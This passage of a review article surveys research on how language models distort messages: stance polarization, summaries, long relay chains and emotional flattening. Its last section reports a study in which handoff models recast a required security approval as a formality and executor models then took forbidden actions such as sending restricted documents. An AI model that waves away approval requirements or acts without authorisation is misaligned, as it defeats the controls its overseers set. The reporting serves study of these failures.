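The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model that scored 0.570 by default. They suspected that the order of the options was biasing its choices, so they had it read each argument five times with the options shuffled and averaged the results, which gave 0.569. Removing the randomness from the reading step also made almost no difference, at 0.571. Giving the model three worked examples at each step produced 0.573. A prompt that asked it to choose the stance in words before converting it to a letter produced 0.559, the average of the five rates in the paper's appendix (the main text gives 0.589). Reflection, an instruction to compare the draft or the chosen answer with the original and revise it if they didn't match, produced 0.586.

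Reflection was the only remedy they also tried on GPT-5.4, in three versions, each building on the last. The second version asked the model to check its work from the perspective of an impartial third party. The third kept that wording and set the model's reasoning effort to medium, so it produced more intermediate text before answering. The last column of the table shows the simpler measure from above, whether the message kept its original stance (for, neutral or against).

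| GPT-5.4 setting | SPR | Polarization | "Agree" flipped | "Neutral" preserved | Side preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.076 | 0.703 | 0.923 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.283 | 0.192 | 0.699 | 0.898 |
| Third-person reflection | 0.637 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.721 | 0.880 |
| Third-person reflection, medium effort | 0.775 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0.607 | 0.913 |

The rise to 0.775, the one large improvement in the study, came from the moderate stances, where the rate for "agree" went from 0.147 to 0.722 and the rate for "disagree" from 0.136 to 0.666. But none of the three versions kept messages on the right side more often than the default. Reflection alone made the model more likely to flip a mild agreement into disagreement. Medium effort removed nearly all of that flipping, but gave 39 per cent of neutral senders an opinion they didn't have.

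It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reflection, because the researchers did not test medium effort with the default prompts. The extra reasoning alone may have produced most of the improvement.

### Whether the writing or the reading is at fault

When a mild "disagree" is read as a strong one, the argument may have been written too forcefully, or the reading model may have exaggerated it. To tell these errors apart, Liu and colleagues gave nine people 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each of five stances. Without using AI, the readers chose which of the five stances each argument expressed. The researchers attributed an error to the writing when the readers' majority choice differed from the assigned stance, and to the reading when GPT-5.4's choice differed from that majority.

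By this test, 26 of the 100 arguments had writing errors and 53 had reading errors; some had both. The two kinds of error occurred on different stances. When the assigned stance was "disagree", the people labelled all 20 arguments correctly, while GPT-5.4 labelled them all "disagree strongly". One of these arguments was that abandoning AI would throw away benefits in medicine and education, and that there should be limits on dangerous uses and human oversight where the stakes are high. Unlike the people, the model apparently did not take these recommendations as a sign of moderation.

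When GPT-5.4 was assigned the stance "agree", it should have argued mildly for abandoning AI, but the majority of the readers judged each of its 20 arguments to be against abandoning it. One began by stating that AI should not be abandoned and went on to call for rules on privacy and bias. When the assigned stance was "agree strongly", the model argued correctly for abandoning AI in all 20 cases. A likelier explanation than a general bias against that position is that mild agreement with "abandon" is hard to express. Someone who is only somewhat worried about AI would normally want to restrict it, and text that recommends restriction reads as opposition to a ban. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar confusion between cautious support and opposition in other arguments, as well as trouble with negation and with words such as "ban", but they don't claim to have found the cause.

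This proposition is also unusual. Over all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 flipped "agree" only 7.6 per cent of the time.

The same readers provide some evidence on another objection, that people might not be able to tell "agree" from "agree strongly" either. Individual readers matched the majority choice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favours the people because each person's own choice counted towards the majority, but it still shows that the arguments contained clues to strength that the model missed. People disagreed with the majority about a quarter of the time, so a score of 1 is probably unachievable.

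Liu and colleagues also reply that in all nine models, moderate positions came out strong (polarization) more often than strong ones came out weak (weakening). If strength were simply hard to read, the two errors should be about equally common. But the task itself may favor polarization, because a 100-word argument for one side leaves little room for doubts. A person who had to write one might also sound more certain than they were. Nobody in the study wrote arguments by hand, so we don't know how much polarization would occur if one person wrote the argument and another read it.

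### What a stance leaves out

A stance is a small part of an intent. The five-point scale can express how strongly the flood coordinator opposes breaching the levee, but it can't express "not without the county engineer's approval" or why she wants the north road open. Liu and colleagues reduced messages to a proposition and a stance so that their method would work on any topic, and they suggest extending the method to tone, framing and emphasis. They also propose applying the matrix repeatedly to study longer chains of models.

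The experiment also left out things a real sender would normally provide. The writing model received a letter and had to invent every reason, whereas a person usually has reasons and can correct a draft that overstates them. The model was also banned from naming the stance, so it could not use the simplest remedy, a sentence like "I lean towards this but don't feel strongly". The ban was necessary because the reading model could otherwise have just copied the answer. But it means the figures measure how well models convey the strength of a stance by implication, and a sender who can state it outright should do better.

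The models ran between January and June 2026, and OpenAI and its competitors have released newer ones since. These won't necessarily do better, given that GPT-5.4 scored well below the older GPT-4.1. The medium-effort result is more encouraging, because it suggests that a model can preserve moderate positions when it reasons more.

### What senders do with a draft

Human senders do not reliably correct a draft's style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three e-mails to a supervisor. They wrote the first alone and received an AI draft for each of the other two, one direct and one indirect and apologetic, which they could edit or ignore. Their e-mails moved towards the draft's style, and moved furthest when that style was foreign to the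 sender's culture, as the direct draft was for Japanese employees and the apologetic one for Americans.

Sakai and colleagues measured style by counting markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words, and no supervisor read the resulting e-mails. But the drafts also differed in force. In one scenario, an employee wants leave at short notice for a friend's wedding. In the direct draft, the employee writes that missing the wedding is "truly not an option for me", which sounds like a decision. In the other, the employee apologises repeatedly and humbly asks for permission, which leaves the supervisor free to refuse. The requested days differ too, Wednesday to Friday in one draft and Thursday evening to Sunday in the other. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that contrasted most, so everyday drafts would presumably change the e-mails less.

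Other evidence on writers points away from polarization. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people with no firm opinion may have left more of the writing to it. The result is compatible with *Stance Drift*, where the model always received a stance to argue for, because a model with no instructions about the conclusion may well produce a balanced essay.

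Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections, the meaning changed significantly. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. It kept the conclusion but added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A sender who skimmed the result for spelling would probably miss these changes.

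### What recipients do with the result

In a field experiment on real workplace e-mail, *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent e-mails for three weeks under three conditions: unaided, rewritten by GPT-5 in a playful tone, and rewritten by GPT-5 in a professional tone. Across 16,880 e-mails, the playful versions were more positive and the professional ones less positive, but neither kind of rewriting directly changed how often recipients opened or answered the e-mails, or how quickly they responded. The study did not measure what recipients understood.

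Recipients opened and answered a sender's e-mails more often when the tone was more positive, and Ben-Zion and Lazebnik infer that rewriting influences recipients indirectly, through tone. That inference is doubtful, at least for opening, because people decide whether to open an e-mail before reading most of it. Senders may just write more cheerfully to people who already answer them. Someone who replies promptly may also still have misunderstood the request.

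Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, asked 214 Chinese civil servants to judge citizens' messages, including complaints and reports of emergencies, before and after a model rewrote them. The civil servants found the rewritten messages clearer, more respectful and easier to deal with, but the rewriting had no consistent effect on how urgent the messages seemed. This is mildly reassuring, since politeness could easily have hidden an emergency. However, the civil servants were answering a survey and did not have to act on the messages, and a message can seem clearer because the model has removed a complication that mattered.

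Recipients also draw conclusions from a sender's use of AI. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports a study of 1,100 professionals in which AI made managers' e-mails look more professional, but regular use could undermine employees' trust. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) proposes a reason: a message labelled as AI-assisted reveals less about the sender's character. For example, an apology normally shows that the sender took the trouble to write it. A recipient who suspects that a model wrote it loses that evidence, even if the sender would have used the same words.

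In Nguyen, Fu and colleagues' *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), people played a human-resources officer handling awkward situations by e-mail, while GPT-4o played the employees and judged the outcome. The players' own e-mails succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time, and rewriting by a model often helped. But when ten different models judged the e-mails, the weaker models preferred blunt messages and the stronger ones preferred subtle ones. If an assistant screens a recipient's mail, its interpretation of a message may therefore depend on which model it uses.

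### Summaries that strengthen claims and calm tempers

Much of the evidence on summaries comes from outside the workplace, and it shows drift in both directions. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports on a study of 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts, in which six of ten models systematically exaggerated. A typical change turned "was effective in this study" into "is effective". Asking the models for more accuracy made them exaggerate more often. This exaggeration resembles polarization because it turns cautious statements into firm ones.

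Emotion, by contrast, tends to weaken. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries toned down the anger in 56.1 per cent of angry articles and introduced anger into only 2.3 per cent of the others. The pattern was weaker for fear, which the summaries reduced in 21.2 per cent of fearful articles and added to 11.7 per cent of the others. If workplace assistants behave the same way, a furious complaint containing a tentative diagnosis could arrive as a calm message that states the diagnosis confidently. The recipient would then be too sure of the cause and underestimate how upset the sender was.

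Few studies check what readers understand afterwards. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of research, describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong reading skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. The proposed explanation is that the summaries left out details they would have used. Readers also may not know they are looking at a summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about a fifth of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether they had seen an AI summary.

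Hospitals provide the closest thing to a workplace test, because doctors depend on their colleagues' notes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and scored the AI version higher in 25 of 70 cases. Some of them complained that the human version in those cases lacked detail, so human summaries may also be incomplete. One AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. The record showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the relevant blood test had not yet taken place. The summary was right about the increase, but the reason was invented, which could mislead the next doctor deciding whether to change the dose.

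*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of a summary tool in use at several hospitals, identifies missing information as the main problem and describes it as harder to detect than invented content. A doctor can check a strange claim against the notes, but she would have to read the notes in full to find an omission.

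## What is lost when machines relay to machines before a person reads

The summary a manager reads may be based on another summary. One program might condense a batch of reports, a second merge the result with other material, and a third adapt it to the reader, with only the last version reaching a person. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built relay chains of 100 stages to find out what repeated processing does to a text, then gave the results to human readers. The original texts were written for the experiment and had no real sender, and the readers answered a survey but didn't have to act on what they read.

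### One news story and a hundred handoffs

Every stage used the same model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of the stages before it. The model received the previous stage's text and an instruction to share "the important parts of this information" with the next AI agent. After stage 100, the instruction was instead to share the text with a human reader. The researchers ran 100 independent chains from each starting text.

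The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city called Riverside, which plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The researchers marked 26 details in it, from the name of the city to a councillor's warning that the budget was likely to increase. On average, 8.8 of the 26 (34 per cent) remained at the end, and the story had shrunk to about 50 words.

| Kind of detail | Share surviving 100 stages | Stage by which half had gone |
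|---|---|---|
| Place | 100% | Never |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | After 100 |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |

A reader at the end of the chain would usually learn where the story took place and how much money was involved, but often not who had said what. Almost no hedges or quotations remained.

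In Ghafouri and Ferrara's counts for this story, claims disappeared as fast as hedges, and both had fallen to half after a single stage. They suggest that losing hedges inflates certainty, because a tentative claim reaches the reader without its "likely", but these counts don't really show that. If a chain drops the councillor's forecast along with the word "likely", the reader knows less but isn't overconfident.

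The final rewrite for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details, raising the average from 8.7 to 8.8. The data processing inequality predicts this, since the model had only the 50-word version to work from. A crude automatic check might also have missed the loss. The final versions stayed on topic but lacked two-thirds of the marked details, and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, still had a similarity of 0.78 to the original's.

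### Most of the loss comes early

About two-thirds of the details disappeared within the first 20 stages. After that the average levelled off at around nine.

The compounding formula, in which every handoff loses the same share of the remaining details, cannot produce this curve. A constant loss of about 1.1 per cent per handoff would leave 34 per cent of the details after 100 handoffs, but it would leave 21 of the 26 after 20 handoffs, when the real chains had about nine. A loss of 5.3 per cent fits the first 20 handoffs but would leave only a tenth of one detail after 100.

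The formula fails because some details are lost more easily than others. Early stages remove the fragile details, so later stages receive mostly robust ones and lose little. The loss rate therefore falls along the chain, which had seemed only a theoretical possibility.

Not every chain levels off in this way. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models rephrase 30 news documents 100 times, instructing them to preserve the full meaning. Factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly settled by the end.

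### Texts that converge

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed describing where such chains end up in terms of attractors, an idea borrowed from research on how human culture changes. An attractor is a state towards which texts converge, even from different starting points. The researchers ran 50-stage chains with six models and 20 human-written texts, and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

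For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope s is between 0 and 1 and each chain's output becomes the next chain's input, the predicted value approaches I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, the starting text has no effect on the predicted outcome.

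Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with the strongest for continuing a text and the weakest for rephrasing it. The attractors' position depended on the model: GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. The shrinking in the Riverside chains may therefore be specific to the model and instruction used there. A model's first output could also be a poor guide to its behaviour in a chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one stage, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine.

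This measure of strength shows how little the end of a chain depends on its starting point, but not how closely the final texts agree with each other. A chain whose final text had a random length every time would get a strength of 1. The four properties also don't measure whether a fact has survived.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found a strong pull of this kind on certainty. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the link speculative to one that called it mathematical fact. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 stages all were close to 4.4. The average gap between the five more hedged versions and the five more assertive ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

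In *Stance Drift*, by contrast, mild opinions came out strong. The model in that study had to argue for a position it had been assigned, whereas here it passed on an existing text. But both changes hide how strong the original opinion was. Suppose one engineer is certain the levee will hold and another thinks it just might. After a long chain of such relays, the flood coordinator would read two reports that sounded about equally sure.

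### Minor points and competing views

To see which arguments survive when machines relay a message, the researchers wrote texts on whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained four arguments. Two were strong, meaning that they come readily to mind and seem relevant to most people, and two were weak. Each argument had eight key terms, and the researchers counted how many remained.

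After 100 stages, the strong arguments had kept 25 per cent of their terms and the weak ones 14 per cent. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well, so the chains showed no clear political bias.

The researchers also sent each argument through a chain alone. The environmental case for apartments, a weak argument, kept 34 per cent of its key terms when sent alone but only 14 per cent when sent with the other three. The argument about the university's reputation fell from 38 to 15 per cent. On average, being sent with others reduced retention by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), as there were only eight arguments. A paraphrase that avoided the key terms would also have counted as a loss.

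If the same is true of orders, a secondary requirement might survive when the sender puts it in a separate message but disappear when it is in the same message as something more dramatic, though nobody tested this.

Another of the texts described three views on how much personal data organisations should collect, and noted that each involves trade-offs. On average, 0.91 of the three views survived, and 59 per cent of the final texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The chains also added instructional language, such as "ensure" and "prioritize". Its share rose from 1.13 to 3.08 per cent, although the original only described what people think. A model rated the texts for advocacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.04 to 1.88. That is still low, but the standard deviation rose from 0.20 to 1.46, so some chains must have ended in text that told the reader what to do. In a flood,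 a background note on the pros and cons of lowering a reservoir could reach a supervisor as advice to lower it.

### Emotion and the final rewrite

The last step mattered much more for emotion than it had for facts. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each dominated by one emotion. A second model read the relayed versions and picked the main emotion from the same list of five. The table shows how often it picked the original emotion.

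| Original emotion | After 100 stages | After rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety persisted through 100 handoffs between models, but a single instruction to address a human removed it from most of the texts, and more than half of the anxious posts became mainly hopeful. The researchers suspect that models trained to be helpful to people treat "helpful" as "positive".

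The reading model could not answer "neutral", so it may have labelled some bland texts hopeful. But it also rated how negative or positive each text was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and the anxious posts went from 2.55 to 5.14, so their tone did change.

The researchers applied the human-facing instruction only to texts that had already passed through 100 stages. It might affect the tone of a fresh message less, since such a message has more concrete detail supporting its tone. The final step still deserves attention because almost every relay that ends with a person has one, and worry conveys information. For example, a coordinator who sounds frightened about the hospital's generators is telling the supervisor to check them first, even if she doesn't list them first.

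The emotion also weakened. In a separate set of posts, the rating of the most excited one, which had words in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The rating of the second most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below that of a post that had been only mildly emotional to begin with.

### What readers noticed

The researchers then recruited about 200 people online for each of the five kinds of content. Participants read either original texts or versions that had gone through 100 stages and then been rewritten for humans. The table gives the main results, with Cohen's d (the difference between means, measured in standard deviations) where the paper reports it.

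| Text | Measure | Original | Relayed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library story | Factual questions answered correctly, of 4 | 3.24 | 1.69 | – |
| Library story | Gave sufficient information (1–7) | 3.49 | 2.86 | – |
| Sweeteners, hedged | Credible (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 | – |
| Sweeteners, assertive | Credible (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 | – |
| Data privacy | Presents multiple perspectives fairly (1–7) | 5.90 | 4.85 | 0.92 |
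| Campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 | 1.78 |
| Mildly emotional post | Feels genuine (1–7) | 5.25 | 3.72 | 0.97 |
| Highly emotional post | Feels genuine (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.74 | 0.87 |

Readers of the relayed library story answered 42 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the original. Nearly all of the drop came from two questions. Only 2 per cent knew how many jobs the project would create and 1 per cent could name the councillor who opposed it, while 78 per cent knew the sum invested and 88 per cent the level of public support. They remembered the two surviving facts about as well as readers of the original remembered the full story. The other two were no longer in the text, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

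Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying makes text more credible while removing substance. They also describe relayed text as more polished, but their result tables contain no rating of polish. The conclusion about credibility combines findings from different texts, because they measured recall on the library story and credibility on the sweetener texts. Readers rated the relayed library story as less informative, so they did notice that something was missing. Readers of the privacy text, the campus text and the posts also rated the relayed versions worse on fairness or genuineness, and only the sweetener texts seemed to improve.

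The researchers had written those texts to sound either very doubtful or very sure, and readers rated both originals below the midpoint of the credibility scale. The chains turned them into more ordinary prose, which may be what readers liked. No experiment compared the credibility of a normally worded text with that of its relayed version.

The result for the hedged text is still worrying, because relaying removed some of the text's doubt without adding evidence, and readers then found its level of confidence more appropriate (4.74 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.72). They also said they would be more willing to share it, but not more willing to use sweeteners themselves.

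A supervisor might likewise sense that a relayed order is missing something, which would be a reason to ask for the original. But he wouldn't know from that sense alone that the missing part was the engineer's approval.

### Instructions and settings that reduce the damage

The model in these chains was told to relay the important parts, so it was following instructions when it shortened the story. Other experiments show how much the instruction matters.

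Mohamed and colleagues mostly studied translation. They had models that are small by current standards (seven to nine billion parameters) translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. Translating through French did little damage, but translating through Thai did a lot. In one Thai chain, the original document reported that a lorry driver was fined after the lorry's load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the story was that a bus had been fined. By the hundredth, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

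The lorry story became false while staying about the same length, whereas the stories in the Riverside chains mostly got shorter. The researchers tracked accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into small statements and has a judge model check each one against the original. This detects invented and altered statements but can miss omissions, because a text that keeps one true fact and drops the rest contains nothing false. Counting how many of the 26 details survive detects omissions but can miss invented statements. A relayed order could therefore pass either check and fail the other.

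In tests with Llama-3.1-8B on 30 news documents, two changes reduced the distortion. The first was lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds of translation between English and French, then stayed stable. At 1.0, the setting in the Riverside chains, accuracy fell fastest and kept falling. The second change was a stricter prompt telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details, which preserved more than the usual prompt or a bare request to translate.

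A low temperature makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more faithful. If the most likely wording leaves out a condition, the model will omit that condition nearly every time. The improvement for French suggests that many of the errors there came from random sampling, but a stage that summarises may have systematic biases that a lower temperature doesn't correct.

The second piece of evidence on instructions comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that use language models to simulate human groups. It reports an audit of 576 such studies and reruns of five experiments. One experiment was a telephone game with 15 agents, whose original instructions told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the messages lost their similarity to the original significantly faster. They concluded that the instructions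 had produced the earlier study's high fidelity.

They also found no significant difference between agents without the phrase and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). This doesn't show that the two behave alike. The estimated difference was larger than the one between the neutral and accurate conditions, but much less precise. They again measured overall similarity, which stayed fairly high in the Riverside chains even though most details were lost.

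An instruction to be accurate is an easy precaution for someone passing on an order, though it spoils an experiment meant to simulate human gossip. None of these studies tested the instruction on Gemini with the library story, so we don't know how many of the 17 lost details it would have saved.

### From news stories to orders

An order in an office or a flood control room would rarely pass through 100 models. It might go through three or four, but details are lost fastest in the first few handoffs. In the library story, 12 of the 26 details belonged to kinds that had fallen to half by the third stage. On average, at least six details, or 23 per cent of the total, had presumably gone from those kinds alone by then. By comparison, the constant loss of 3 per cent per handoff that Darapaneni and colleagues used as an illustration adds up to under 9 per cent after three handoffs.

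Even a short chain therefore does more damage than its length suggests, and repairs should focus on the first handoffs, before the fragile details are lost.

Real chains also differ from the experimental ones in that their stages usually have different jobs, and often different models, whereas every stage in the experiments repeated the same instruction. A stage that extracts deadlines may keep dates that a general summary would drop, but remove everything else. The experiments can't show whether such a mixture would lose more or less overall. In the translation experiments, combining two models did worse than either alone for French, but for Thai the result fell between those of the two models.

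The largest uncertainty is whether models relay orders the way they relay news stories. Much of a news story is background that readers can do without, and most editors would accept a summary of a story about libraries that left out the vote count. In "do not breach the levee without the county engineer's approval", every part affects what the supervisor may do. A model might relay such a message more carefully if it recognises it as an order.

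The model might also treat the clause about approval as a qualification. In the library story, hedges, claims and quotations were among the first details to go, while the city's name and the sum of money lasted. If the same pattern held here, the levee, the road and the hospital would probably still be in the message that reached the supervisor, but the engineer's approval could be lost as early as the first handoff. If the model instead treated the approval as the main point of the sentence, the approval could last as long as the $4.7 million did.

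## How a requirement can stay in the text and stop binding

A long relay might drop the requirement for the engineer's approval altogether, as the Riverside chains dropped most hedges and quotations. But the requirement could also reach the supervisor and still not stop him from digging, if a model along the way describes the approval as paperwork that can follow later.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of loss in simulated office work. In its leading example, the task is to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. Company rules require a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. A model acting as reviewer reads the full record, flags the missing approval as a blocker and suggests requesting approval as a safe alternative. A second model, which writes the handoff, still mentions the approval but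 calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and recommends sending the summary. A third model, the executor, sees the handoff but not the company's rules. It acknowledges that approval is missing but requests the send action anyway.

No people took part in the study. A fixed record of rules and permissions replaced the sender, and a model replaced the recipient.

### Four parts of a binding condition

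Sun and colleagues describe a binding condition with four fields:

- **Stop status:** the recipient may not take a certain action for now.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen before the recipient may take it.
- **Responsible authority:** who can make that happen.
- **Fallback:** what the recipient may do in the meantime.

The flood order forbids breaching the levee (stop status) without the approval (prerequisite) of the county engineer (authority). It has no fallback, so the supervisor was in serious difficulty when the engineer's phone was dead.

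For each field, let r be 1 if the handoff still contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The completeness of the handoff is then

C = r(stop) × r(prerequisite) × r(authority) × r(fallback)

Completeness (C) measures content, and it is zero if any field is missing. Sun and colleagues separately score force, which is whether the handoff still makes the action depend on the condition. They call the content property semantic availability and the force property operational preservation. In the example, the executor can still see that approval is missing, but that fact no longer determines what it does. A bare "do not send this yet" has the opposite problem, because it requires the reader to wait without stating what must happen before she can send.

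### Damaged text and forbidden actions

The main experiment ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. The tasks included exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents and changing audit logs. In every episode the reviewer had correctly detected the condition, and the permissions never changed, so a missed detection can't explain what happened later.

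In 336 control episodes, the handoff carried the condition forward directly, and no executor took the forbidden action. In the other 960, a model wrote the handoff under ordinary pressure, such as a deadline or repeated assurances that the risk was low. The table shows some of the results.

| Kind of handoff | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
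| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Condenses the record over several stages (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fits the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cites a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Condenses the record but keeps its fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Multihop compression damaged the text most, but ownership deferral led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. Based on the underlying counts, at most a third of the handoffs weakened by compression led to a forbidden action, compared with at least about half of those weakened by deferral.

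This is partly due to the scoring, which could count a handoff as weakened because it lacked a fallback, even if it still contained a clear instruction to stop. Also, 46 per cent of handoffs kept a fallback after compression, so many executors had a safe action to choose.

A misleading statement about approval is probably also more dangerous than no statement. An executor told nothing about approval may still hesitate to send a company document to outsiders, but being told that someone will handle it gives the executor a reason to go ahead. In one deferral example, the handoff left a memory note that looked like authorisation and passed the executor the duty to get approval without naming anyone. The study didn't test this explanation separately.

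Sun and colleagues also scored which fields had disappeared or weakened. In 600 episodes, including those with ownership deferral, a model wrote the handoff in a single step. The stop status was lost in 14.8 per cent of these handoffs, but 33.8 per cent of the episodes ended in a forbidden action. So in at least 19 per cent of the episodes, the executor took the forbidden action even though the handoff was scored as still containing a stop. The scoring relies partly on matching words, so it may have counted a phrase like "should not block the deadline" as a stop.

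The 31.9 per cent figure for multihop compression isn't stable. The model simulated all the stages in a single response, and a smaller comparison with 48 episodes per experimental condition gave much worse results. Light summaries weakened a quarter of the conditions attached to the instructions and caused no forbidden actions. Handoffs with two simulated stages weakened all of them, and 54.2 per cent of these handoffs led to forbidden actions. The rate rose to 83.3 per cent with three stages and the suggestion that everyone had agreed to deliver. The damage score had already reached its maximum at two stages, so it couldn't measure whatever made the executors behave worse at three.

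### Repairing the handoff or changing the executor

Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, 95.3 per cent of which had weakened the condition, through two executor setups each. They either repaired the handoff or left it unchanged and changed what the executor was working with. "Recognised" in the table means the executor treated the condition as a blocker.

| Change | Condition recognised | Forbidden action |
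|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Restore all except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restore all except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |
| Tell the executor to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Give the executor the result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0.0% |

The full repair also changed the recommended action to the fallback, so the executor may just have followed the new recommendation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the repair without the fallback didn't make this change and still led to no forbidden actions.

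In another comparison, the researchers added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. Without an added field, 81.2 per cent of the handoffs led to a forbidden action. Restating the prerequisite only lowered the rate to 73.4 per cent. The rate fell to 21.9 per cent when the added field named the authority, 10.9 per cent when it gave the fallback, and zero when it restored the stop status. A sender who wants to protect a condition should therefore state what the recipient may not do, because a recipient can easily acknowledge a reminder that approval is missing and then ignore it.

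The authorisation check worked almost as well as the full repair when judged only by actions. But it didn't change the handoffs, and only 10.9 per cent of them contained all four fields. Suppose a night supervisor reads that the engineer's approval is a formality, but calls her anyway because he always does. Nothing goes wrong, and anyone reviewing the night's events would conclude that the order got through. The day supervisor, who doesn't have that habit, then takes over the same log and may not call her.

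A check at the point of action can still catch errors from any earlier stage, including ones that nobody thought to look for, but it has to happen every time someone uses the record.

### How far the experiment exaggerates

The executor's normal instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative. They required a safe fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker or a duty to check approval, but not if it contained only caveats. These instructions largely explain the result, because an executor that obeys them will send the summary once the handoff has turned a blocker into a caveat. The 85.2 per cent therefore reflects complete trust in a bad handoff, and the 1.6 per cent shows how much of the harm depends on that trust.

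The objection applies to the actions but not to the damaged text, because a model had already written the handoff by the time the executor read it. The findings about the text are limited for a different reason. The researchers chose the pressures, so their rates apply to handoffs written under those pressures and don't show how common such handoffs are in a real office. The tasks were also synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. A real employee could ask a colleague, or might notice that the security team had said unusually little about a document leaving the company.

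The choice of models matters even more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with and without extended reasoning, produced 219 of the 272 forbidden actions in the main experiment. The other four configurations took the forbidden action in about 6 per cent of their episodes, and GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 23 per cent of its episodes had a weakened handoff. In a further 68 episodes per configuration, GPT-5.4 weakened the condition in 2.9 per cent of episodes without extended reasoning and 17.6 per cent with it. More reasoning had helped GPT-5.4 preserve moderate opinions in *Stance Drift*, but it evidently doesn't help preserve every part of a message. The samples are small, though, and the difference is about ten episodes.

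Five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without access to the researchers' scores. Their majority verdict matched those scores 93 per cent of the time on whether the condition still restricted action, but only 65 per cent of the time on whether the handoff named the responsible authority. The overall finding is therefore more secure than the details about the responsible authority.

### Facts that outlast the rules on their use

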